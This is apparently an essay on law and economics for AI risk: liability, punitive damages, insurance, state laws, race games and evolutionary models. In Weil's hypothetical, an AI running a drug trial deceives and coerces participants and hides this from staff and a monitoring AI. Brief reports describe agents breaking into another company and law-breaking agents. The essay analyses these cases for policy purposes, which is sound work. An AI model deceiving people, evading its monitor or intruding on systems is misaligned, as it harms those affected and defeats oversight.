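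These determinants favor liability for some AI risks and regulation for others. Liability works well when an agent deletes a customer's files, because the customer notices, knows who sold the agent and can sue a company that is able to pay. Regulation is better suited to the risk that an agent helps somebody make a dangerous pathogen, because the harm may exceed any company's assets and investigators may never learn which system helped. Officials may know less than the developer about how likely that harm is, but developers can't estimate the probability precisely either, so their advantage in knowledge is smaller than in most industries.

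In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge of the risk, and liability falls short because some companies are never sued or cannot pay.

A tax on risk could also fill the gap, since a company would pay it before any accident. For the $10 billion company, a tax of $90 million would raise its expected cost to the full $100 million. Shavell concluded in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that governments should use liability fully and add a tax only for harm that would not lead to a lawsuit. To set the right tax, however, the government would have to know that the chance of an accident was 1 in 1,000. Weil thinks this makes a tax on AI risk impractical. Carbon taxes are easier because officials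 can measure emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He wants courts to charge companies for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' losses) when a similar failure causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for.

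In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

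The example leaves out how often such a risky system causes a smaller accident first. If it does so only one time in ten, a company that expects to pay $2 billion after a smaller accident faces an average charge of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Shavell's rule for companies that sometimes escape suit would make the award ten times as large, or $20 billion, which would bankrupt many developers. The approach works better for smaller risks. The $10 billion company left $90 million of expected harm unpaid. If its system had a one in ten chance of causing a small accident first, punitive damages of $900 million would cover the gap, and the company could pay them.

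Existing law makes large punitive damages for AI accidents hard to win. They traditionally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and Weil's example uses a ratio of 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but a legislature cannot remove the constitutional limit.

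Estimating the risk is harder still. If the chance of catastrophe in the clinical trial was 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the right award is $200 million instead of $2 billion, and no expert today could reliably tell those probabilities apart. Weil replies that any policy against AI risk depends on a similar estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how a particular system failed.

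Weil accepts that punitive damages for small accidents are a poor way to prevent large ones if small accidents rarely precede them. Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. A developer could train its agents never to mislead patients in a drug trial, for example, but leave their general willingness to deceive unchanged. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes basing punitive damages partly on how closely the two risks are correlated. Companies would then pay the most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need evidence about that correlation, and little of it exists yet.

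He also wants developers of potentially dangerous systems to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more capable models. A developer could not release its system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover the risk or raised enough money to cover it itself. In February 2026 he was still presenting this as part of a framework that included strict liability and punitive damages, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026). Insurers would have to judge how careful each developer is because, in Shavell's analysis, insurance preserves the full incentive to take care only when premiums reflect care that the insurer can observe. An insurer that could not inspect developers' tests would charge careful and careless companies the same.

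*Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that litigation reduces catastrophic risk under some conditions and may increase it under others, so lawmakers should sometimes remove liabilities as well as add them. Litigation could increase the risk from AI because a developer that fears a jury will read its internal test results has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down.

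### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

Character.ai has already been through much of this process. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had not told a parent or offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots. Other families sued, and the company introduced new limits for minors. Early in 2026 Character.ai and Google settled several of these cases. Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued the company that year, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported.

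Character.ai, valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, its owner listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and liabilities in the same range. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the claims from states, international regulators and private plaintiffs together. It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff.

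Much of what made the company valuable had already gone elsewhere. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Disney hired its chief executive and several technical staff, and agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. Anyone with an unsettled claim now depends on what is left. One possible remedy Shavell lists is to make a second party liable if it has some control over the party that cannot pay. Google's part in the settlements gave some families access to a defendant with far more money, though they obtained it by agreement.

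Lawsuits have increased the amount of money OpenAI could lose. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Florida had sued the company, and courts had refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

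Other suits will test how far courts hold developers responsible when a person commits the harmful act. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

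Legislators are considering broader rules, such as New Jersey's A5607, which would treat chatbots as products and make providers liable for any injury to a user, even if they had taken all reasonable care. Each violation would also carry a $5,000 civil penalty. The bill came out of its first committee on 19 October and had not passed either house, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. It is close to the strict liability that Weil recommends, but it covers only harm to users, so the victims of an attack that a chatbot helped to plan would have to rely on other law.

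Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). U.S. senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties would partly avoid the judgment-proof problem, because the threat of prison can deter managers even when their company couldn't pay damages.

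### Two companies in a race

Liability is weakest when one company's actions lead another to take less care. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from the model and get closer to the frontier, and OpenAI takes less care to stay ahead. If OpenAI's next system then causes harm, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil accepts that races may call for other tools, such as international coordination and exemptions from the antitrust laws that can prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down.

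A small game shows why competitors might want such an agreement. Two companies share a market worth $10 billion. Each can test its next system for six months or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes $8 billion and leaves $2 billion to the other. Every rushed release also costs each company $1 billion in expected losses, because an accident would damage customers' trust in both. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

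| | Company B tests | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **Company A rushes** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A earns $7 billion by rushing and $5 billion by testing. If B rushes, A earns $3 billion by rushing and $1 billion by testing. Rushing earns A $2 billion more either way, and the same is true for B, so both rush and earn $3 billion each. If both had tested, each would have earned $5 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading AI companies.

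A coordination agreement can change the result if its expected penalty for rushing exceeds the $2 billion gain. A $3 billion fine is enough if the other side detects at least 70% of violations, but not if it detects half. Liability can have the same effect. If a rushed release does an expected $2.5 billion of harm to the public and the company has to pay for it, testing becomes the better choice for both companies, even without an agreement.

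The payoffs also depend on how much a company would lose from its own accident. If a rushed release cost its maker more than $3 billion in expected losses instead of $1 billion, neither company would rush, and no agreement would be necessary. Companies may revise their estimate of these losses after a frightening incident, such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also broke into another company, Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training and later suggested the company might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

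On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that became necessary. According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

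The letter is a request to the government and does not commit any signatory or company to slowing down. But the request matters for the game, because an agreement depends on each side being able to see whether the other complies. Tools that raised the detection rate from 50% to 70% would make the $3 billion fine effective.

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name somebody to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

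Under those terms, a company could appoint its auditor, set up its committee and still release as fast as it liked. In the game, the accord removes the $2 billion gain from rushing only if public embarrassment costs a company at least that much. An auditor could still make a later agreement easier to enforce, because the companies would already be used to letting outsiders in. Companies can also drop promises that carry no penalties. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

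### What state laws require

American states have gone further than the accord by putting duties into law. Most of these duties govern how companies behave, and companies can usually release a system without government approval.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Employees who report dangers have legal protection. | Up to $1 million per violation |
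| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots tell users that they are talking to an AI where they might think otherwise, and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

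New York also requires developers to register starting in November 2026, before the rest of the RAISE Act takes effect, as WXXI News and Mondaq reported. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. California's legislators considered audits for SB 53 but dropped them before passing it. Audits matter because a published safety framework is only a company's own account of what it does, and without an outside check, a careless company can publish the same document as a careful one.

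The fines in the state laws are too small to stop a race. A penalty of $1 million or even $3 million would hardly affect a company that stood to gain $2 billion by rushing, and the EU can impose much larger fines. The state laws probably matter more for the information they produce. A plaintiff can use a company's published safety framework to show that it broke its own rules. An incident report can help a victim prove what caused the harm, so the company expects to pay in a larger share of cases. Disclosure rules therefore repair one weakness of liability, but they do nothing about harm that costs more than a company can pay.

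### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Regulation can also fail if it covers only some of the companies that build a product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study a game between two companies, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first brings the model to some level of safety, then the specialist makes it safer, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

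With revenue split evenly and no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the level the companies had reached on their own. The generalist can stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then raises safety from 0 to 0.49 alone. Its share of revenue is 0.245 and its cost is about 0.240, so continuing is still barely profitable. The generalist collects 0.245 and pays nothing. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, although nobody broke the rule.

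The drop is small in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety. The drop grows with the generalist's share. A rule that requires at least the level of safety the companies would reach without it cannot lower safety in this way.

They also show that both companies can gain from regulation. If the law requires the generalist to bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist to bring it to 1, each adds 0.5, receives 0.5 of revenue and spends 0.25. Each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and safety doubles. The companies could not rely on a promise to do the same, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the generalist would end up worse off than without the deal. Both would therefore prefer a law that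 held them to it. This holds when the law binds both companies, the penalties are strict, and the requirements are modestly above what each would do alone.

But a company's support for regulation doesn't show that the rule is good. If the regulator set a minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone, the generalist would earn about 0.30, more than the 0.25 it earns under the rule that binds both companies. The specialist would earn almost nothing, and safety would be 0.6 instead of 1. A large developer might sincerely ask for regulation and still lobby for rules that fall mainly on its customers. California regulates both kinds of company, with SB 243 for chatbot operators and SB 53 for large developers.

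The model leaves out competition between generalists and assumes that customers pay more for safer products. That assumption does not fit the ten developers, whose customers could not see how much testing an agent had undergone. If customers paid nothing extra for safety, neither company would invest in it without a law, so a weak rule could not make matters worse.

Customers have a direct role in a model of AI-generated misinformation by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*. Companies choose between accurate and false content, users choose whether to rely on it, and the government chooses whether to regulate. Accurate content gains ground when

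*y*(*R* + *L*) + *zF*(1 + *α*) > *C*.

Here *y* is the share of users who rely on the content, *R* is what a company earns from them if the content is accurate, and *L* is the damage to its reputation if the content is false. The likelihood of regulation is *z*, the reward for complying is *F*, the fine for false content is *α* times *F*, and *C* is the cost of being accurate.

Suppose accuracy costs 5, *R* and *L* add up to 8, and half of users rely on the content. The market then provides an incentive of 4, which is below the cost. If the reward and the fine are each 1, regulation adds at most 2. If the government acts 40% of the time, the total incentive is 4.8, and companies continue to drift towards false content. At 60%, it is 5.2, and they move towards accuracy. Regulation alone would also fail, since even constant enforcement would provide only 2 of the 5 needed. A fine that works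 where users punish bad products can therefore fail where users do not notice them.

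## Whether the two approaches recommend different policies

Li and colleagues study a fine, which is a tool for changing incentives. Yet their formula is about selection, since it gives the condition under which accurate content becomes more common relative to false content. People who think shaping selection and changing incentives are the same policy would expect this, because in their view every penalty does both.

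### One penalty, two effects

One argument that the two approaches can recommend the same policy is that a penalty for carelessness works in both ways. It lowers what a company earns by being careless, which persuades some careless companies to change. Those that don't change have less money for staff, chips and advertising, so they grow more slowly than careful rivals. A government that wants fewer careless systems can therefore set the penalty without knowing which effect is larger.

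A short equation expresses this. Let *x* be the careless companies' share of the market, *a* the payoff to care, *b* the payoff to carelessness and *t* the penalty, all measured as growth per period. The average payoff in the market is *x*(*b* − *t*) + (1 − *x*)*a*. Companies gain market share if their payoff is above the average, and the payoff of careless companies differs from the average by (1 − *x*)(*b* − *t* − *a*). Multiplying by their present share gives the rate at which that share changes:

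d*x*/d(time) = *x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *t* − *a*).

Biologists and economists call this the replicator equation. As long as both kinds of company exist, *x*(1 − *x*) is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the last bracket. Suppose careless companies grow 7% a period and careful ones 5%. Without a penalty, the bracket is 2 percentage points and the careless companies' share rises. A penalty of 2 points keeps the shares constant. If the penalty is larger, *t* exceeds *b* − *a*, the bracket is negative, and the careless companies' share falls.

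The penalty only has to exceed the advantage of being careless, which may be much smaller than a company's total profit. Shavell's theory of liability instead sets the penalty equal to the harm. The two rules lead to the same result when the harm from carelessness exceeds its advantage, because a penalty equal to the harm is then large enough to reverse the trend.

The same equation, possibly with a different speed, describes a market in which no company ever grows or shrinks. Suppose that managers occasionally compare their earnings with those of another company, chosen at random, and copy it if it earns more, with a likelihood that rises with the difference. Comparisons between a careless and a careful company happen in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), and the net flow from one way of working to the other is proportional to *b* − *t* − *a*.

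The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a similar combination in the social sciences. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he argues that a good explanation can account for why a pattern of behaviour is resilient, even if it doesn't explain how the pattern arose. For example, developers might test their systems out of habit. If they stopped, managers might notice they were losing money and resume the tests, or customers might leave for companies that still tested. Either mechanism would explain why testing lasts, and a penalty for untested releases would strengthen both.

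### Companies and buyers that do not calculate

If the two approaches are the same, penalties should work even when people do not respond to incentives. Alchian gives an example in which a rise in wages works this way. Every businessman truthfully tells an economist that he will not employ fewer people because of the rise. But companies that already use less labour for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average company ends up using less labour. Alchian concludes that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary", and that economists can predict the effects of taxes and government policy in the same way.

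In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker made a related argument about consumers. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his model, in which consumers are equally likely to choose any combination of goods that uses up their budget.

Suppose an office spends $100 a month on two AI agents, one tested and one untested, and the untested agent costs $10 a task. If the office divides its money at random, it spends $50 on the untested agent in an average month and buys five tasks. A tax then raises the price to $20. The office still spends $50 on average, but now buys only 2.5 tasks. Part of the drop occurs because the office is poorer. But even with an extra $50 a month, enough to buy as many tasks from each agent as it did on average before the tax, it would buy only 3.75 untested tasks on average.

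Becker also considered consumers who try to keep buying whatever they bought before, ignoring price changes (Peck 2004). But when a tax raises the price of a good, those who bought the most of it can no longer afford their old combination and have to cut back.

This supports the view that, within limits, a price can work without anyone calculating. Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into Becker's remark that irrational households can produce rational markets. Demand falls when the price rises, but the market doesn't necessarily produce a good result. If buyers chose at random, a tax on untested agents would reduce their use but wouldn't steer the remaining use to the tasks where a mistake does the least harm.

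A more serious limit, as an article on Econlib points out, is that Becker's argument needs a constraint that directly restricts what people can choose. A tax on computing meets this condition, since a company that pays it can immediately afford less computing. Liability often doesn't, because a lawsuit that may come in five years doesn't reduce this year's budget, so for now it influences only managers who think ahead. Econlib also reports the economist Israel Kirzner's 1962 reply that somebody in a market must act on purpose, because an equilibrium cannot hold if everyone accepts prices as given.

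### Penalties in models of AI races

Researchers who describe AI development as evolution also use penalties. Since 2019, the computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have been developing game-theoretic models of AI races. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when safe conduct is best for the developers as a group and when evolution selects it. They consider regulation because these conditions differ.

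In the basic model, two teams compete for a prize over many rounds. In each round a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. An unsafe team moves *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a disaster that costs it everything. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million for each round that the race would last between safe teams, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and *p* is 50%. Ignoring smaller costs and benefits, a team earns the following, in millions of dollars per round:

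| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe teams have an equal chance at the prize. An unsafe team always beats a safe one and finishes sooner, so it earns $150 million a round if it avoids disaster. It has a 50% chance of disaster, so it earns $75 million a round on average. Two unsafe teams share the prize and each face the same risk, so each earns $37.5 million a round on average.

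This is another prisoner's dilemma. To predict which conduct will spread, the researchers compare how each does against an equal mix of rivals. Safe teams average $25 million and unsafe teams $56.25 million, so teams that copy whoever does best become unsafe. A fine of more than $31.25 million a round on unsafe teams would make safe teams earn more on average, so safe conduct would spread instead.

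*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives the general conditions. Safety spreads without intervention if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

and it is best for the teams as a group if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

When *s* is 1.5, safety spreads by itself only if the risk of disaster is above 78%, but the teams would be better off with safety whenever the risk is above 33%. Between those values, a penalty can help the teams as well as the public.

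When the risk is below 33%, making the teams safe costs them money. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams would each earn $60 million a round, and a penalty that made both safe would reduce that to $50 million each. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise reports that sanctioning unsafe conduct unconditionally can reduce social welfare in short races, because it over-regulates useful innovation. My figures count only what the developers earn, and harm to anyone else would justify a penalty at lower risks.

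In these models, a team becomes unsafe by imitating more successful teams, so the change happens within actors, even though the mathematics comes from the study of natural selection. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that most of these models assume a race with one winner, whereas several kinds of AI system may coexist, and that the models neglect how users' trust influences developers.

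Hendrycks also uses both descriptions. He writes that "natural selection creates incentives for AI agents to act against human interests". One of the agents he expects to succeed breaks the law when the fines do not exceed the profits. A larger fine would change both that agent's conduct and which agents succeed.

### How long each effect takes

The two effects can differ enormously in speed. Suppose that after a penalty careful companies grow 5% a period and careless ones 3%, and that careless companies start with 90% of the market. If no company changes its ways, the ratio of careless to careful business has to fall from 9:1 to 1:9 before the careless share reaches 10%. That is an 81-fold fall, and it takes

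ln 81 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 229 periods.

If a period is three months, this is 57 years. If instead 30% of the remaining careless companies switch each period, the careless share after *n* periods is 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ, ignoring differences in growth, and falls below 10% after seven periods. A perfectly enforced ban on careless products takes one period.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the Price equation, a standard result from biology that separates the two effects. The equation divides the change in a population's average trait into a selection term, which depends on whether individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, and a term for how descendants differ from their parents. If companies both grow at different rates and switch, the careless share falls by 27.1 percentage points in the first period, with 0.2 points due to selection and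 26.9 due to switching. The difference in growth shortens the whole process by one period.

A much larger penalty would speed up selection. Careless companies would have to shrink by 44% a period for growth alone to bring their share down to 10% in seven periods. A ban is the extreme case, in which they shrink by 100%, so a supporter of the single toolkit can describe it as a very large penalty.

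But the ban's single period is misleading, because companies with 10% of the market would suddenly have to serve ten times as many customers. Many buyers would go without, and the banned companies would have a strong reason to start testing and return. Much of the ban's effect would then come from companies changing their conduct.

Luck also slows selection. Alchian imagines two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. If each company's growth varies randomly by about 20 percentage points a period around its average, then after 217 periods a given careless company would still have about a one in six chance of being ahead of a given careful one that started at the same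 size.

### What Safelite's pay reform changed

Economists have measured both effects of an incentive in at least one case. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, gradually switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen, with roughly their old wage guaranteed as a minimum. In the working paper *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) found that output rose by about 36%. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and the rest came from the company keeping more of its most productive workers and hiring better ones.

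In the version that Lazear (2000) published in the *American Economic Review* under the same title, output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose. According to the extract in ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, the study covered about 3,000 workers over 19 months and attributed about half of the gain in output to the average worker producing more.

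A government that considered only incentives, or only who joins and leaves, would have expected roughly half of this gain. The study is good evidence that one policy can work through both effects, but the two effects may not be equally large elsewhere. In the example of the careless companies, switching accounted for nearly all of the change.

Safelite's workforce also improved because the new pay system attracted the best workers without driving out the worst. Under an hourly wage, fast installers had no financial reason to do more than the company required. Payment for each windscreen made the job more attractive to them, while the guarantee left slow installers no worse off. A penalty on careless AI companies would instead have to work by shrinking the worst ones.

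A worker's output depends on experience as well as incentives. Shaw and Lazear found that workers at an autoglass company produced 53% more after a year in the job than when they started. Any comparison of the same workers before and after a reform has to account for this. The same problem would arise in evaluating a liability law, since developers may also get better at testing just by doing more of it.

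### Whether careful companies already exist

Alchian argues that selection can favor only ways of working that people have actually tried, and he distinguishes the chance that somebody tries one from the chance that it survives once tried. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao model this mathematically. If well-adapted individuals are rare at the start, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread them, and if there are none, it never succeeds. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the expected time has a fixed upper limit, however rare well-adapted individuals were at the start.

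The earlier example shows how large this difference can be. The table gives the number of periods before the careless share falls to 10%.

| How the careless share falls | Starts at 90% | Starts at 99.9% | Starts at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different growth rates only | 229 | 474 | Never |
| 30% of careless companies switch each period | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Perfectly enforced ban | 1 | 1 | 1, but no products remain |

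Managers still have to know a safer way to work before they can switch to it. If nobody has invented one, a penalty can only give companies an incentive to look for one. That incentive is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability.

Relying on selection therefore gives policymakers a reason to protect variety that relying on incentives does not. They might block a merger that would absorb the last careful developer, or help a small company that uses an unusual safety method. Variety can be lower than it looks, since ten companies may sell agents built on the same model. If that model has a dangerous flaw, moving customers from one agent to another will not remove it.

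The theoretical paper *Irrationality proofness* (2013) reaches the related conclusion that competition can remove inefficient companies if rational companies' technology can do everything the inefficient companies' technology can, but not if too many companies are irrational. Consumers can keep making mistakes without leaving the market, so competition might remove a company that wastes money but not customers who keep choosing an agent that misleads them.

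### Who has to notice the penalty

Two hypothetical laws show the difference between the effects. Under the first, a tax office charges careless companies extra and never tells them why. Managers cannot respond to a rule they have never heard of, so the law works only by slowing their companies' growth. Under the second, the government announces a fine for carelessness that every company expects it to enforce, and they all start testing before it takes effect. Carelessness disappears without any company paying the fine or losing customers.

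Disney's letter to Character.ai resembles the announced fine, because the company removed the characters without paying damages. The charge for each token in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market resembles the hidden one. A government that relies on managers to respond needs clear rules and a credible threat. If it relies on selection, it needs to collect the money, and the loss has to slow the company's growth. But investors can keep an unprofitable AI company growing for years, and a fine they cover does little to reduce its market share.

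Learning from penalties is also hard when conditions change quickly. Alchian argues that people can improve by trial and error only if they can compare the results of different choices, which a changing environment prevents. A developer that releases a new model every few months and faces a lawsuit once every few years will struggle to learn which of its decisions caused the harm.

Using penalties to select which systems spread is least useful against a catastrophe that can happen only once, because customers leave and courts award damages only after the harm. An inspector who tests a system before its release can act in time. The threat of a penalty can also lead a manager to act in time, provided that the courts would survive the catastrophe to impose it.

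When AI systems design their own successors, controlling which systems spread may be the only option. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI system's descendants receive but have no control over what the system designs, so they can change only the selection term of the Price equation. Harris assumes that AI systems do not adjust their designs in response to people's behaviour, which rules out any effect of incentives on the systems themselves.

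### What happens to the companies that hold back

Incentives can also backfire if they reach only some companies. Suppose there is no general penalty, so careless companies grow 7% a period and careful ones 5%. A government persuades one careless company with 10% of the market to test its agents, perhaps by offering it a medal. The company now grows more slowly than its rivals, and its share falls to 7.1% after 20 periods and 4.1% after 50 as customers move to companies that do not test.

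If a penalty on every careless company lowers their growth from 7% to 3%, a company that tests its systems gains customers. In the replicator equation, the penalty *t* applies to all careless companies, so the argument that the two approaches share a single toolkit holds only if the actual penalty does too. If careless companies abroad escape it and still grow 7%, they will gain market share from careful companies at home, however large the domestic penalty is.

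The two approaches give different advice here. Someone who looks only at one company's incentives might count it as a success when that company changes. Someone who looks at selection would first ask whether the company will lose customers by changing, and would prefer to act on all competitors at once or to reward companies that hold back. Large buyers could provide that reward by buying only tested agents, for instance. A coordination agreement instead protects companies that hold back by leaving everyone's relative position much as it was.

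### Filters and sanctions

Another difference concerns people's motives, which the replicator equation leaves out. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) distinguishes filters from sanctions as ways for institutions to influence conduct. Filters determine who gets to act and which options they have. Vetting candidates for public office filters people, and a rule that removes an option filters choices. Sanctions leave the people and their options in place but attach rewards or penalties to what they choose.

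In AI policy, withholding chips from a project is a filter on options, and liability is a sanction. A filter on people might resemble the tests that financial regulators use to decide whether somebody is fit to run a bank.

Pettit warns against designing sanctions for the worst people and applying them to everyone. Most people comply most of the time for reasons other than fear of punishment, such as a belief that the required conduct is right, and may never think about what they could gain by breaking the rules. A heavy penalty gives them a reason to start weighing those gains against the punishment. It can also signal that the authorities distrust them, and deprive them of credit for behaving well, since others will assume they acted out of fear.

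He therefore recommends screening before punishing, then using sanctions that support the motives people already have, and reserving harsher penalties for those who still break the rules. By contrast, the policy that follows from the replicator equation is to make *t* larger than *b* − *a* and apply it to everyone at once.

Suppose a penalty persuades 30% of careless companies to become careful each period, but also leads 10% of careful companies to do only what the law demands, which is not enough to be safe. The careless share will then settle at 25%, where equal numbers of companies switch each way, instead of falling towards zero. A larger penalty would lower that share only if it raised the first rate by proportionally more than the second.

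There is evidence that penalties can have this effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. The fine was small, so the study does not show that a large one would have failed.

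Lazear wrote that his data from Safelite refuted claims that paying for output can reduce it. But Safelite's installers already worked for money, and the company could easily count the windscreens they fitted. Safety work at an AI developer is harder to measure, and some of it depends on employees reporting problems that nobody asked them to look for. *Litigating Catastrophe* suggests that liability may lead managers to write less down, and a penalty with that effect could discourage such reporting.

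A company with good motives can still lose market share to careless competitors, so Pettit's approach would need a background penalty large enough to remove the advantage of carelessness. Careful companies would rarely need the penalty as a reason to test, but it would have to apply reliably to companies that do not test.

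## What happens when the test for safe AI makes mistakes

Filters and fines both depend on someone distinguishing safe systems from dangerous ones, or careful companies from careless ones. For example, an inspector examines agents before release, a buyer compares scores, or a court decides whether a developer took enough care. Any of them may use a measure only loosely related to safety. Even with a good measure, they may misjudge individual cases and penalize a careful developer for carelessness.

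### A charge that lowered accuracy

Pilgrim and colleagues had exact measurements in their simulated market, because they knew which answers were right and how many tokens each agent had written. Even so, in the market that charged for tokens, the agents' accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, too low for anyone to want to hire them. The researchers never put a price on accuracy in that market.

Each round, all twenty agents worked on the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). A language model usually does better on such problems if it writes out the steps. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could write out the steps only in its answer, and the token market charged for each one.

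The payment rules determined which agents could survive. Where a wrong answer cost 500 units, an agent that was right with probability *q* earned an average of

100 − 500(1 − *q*)

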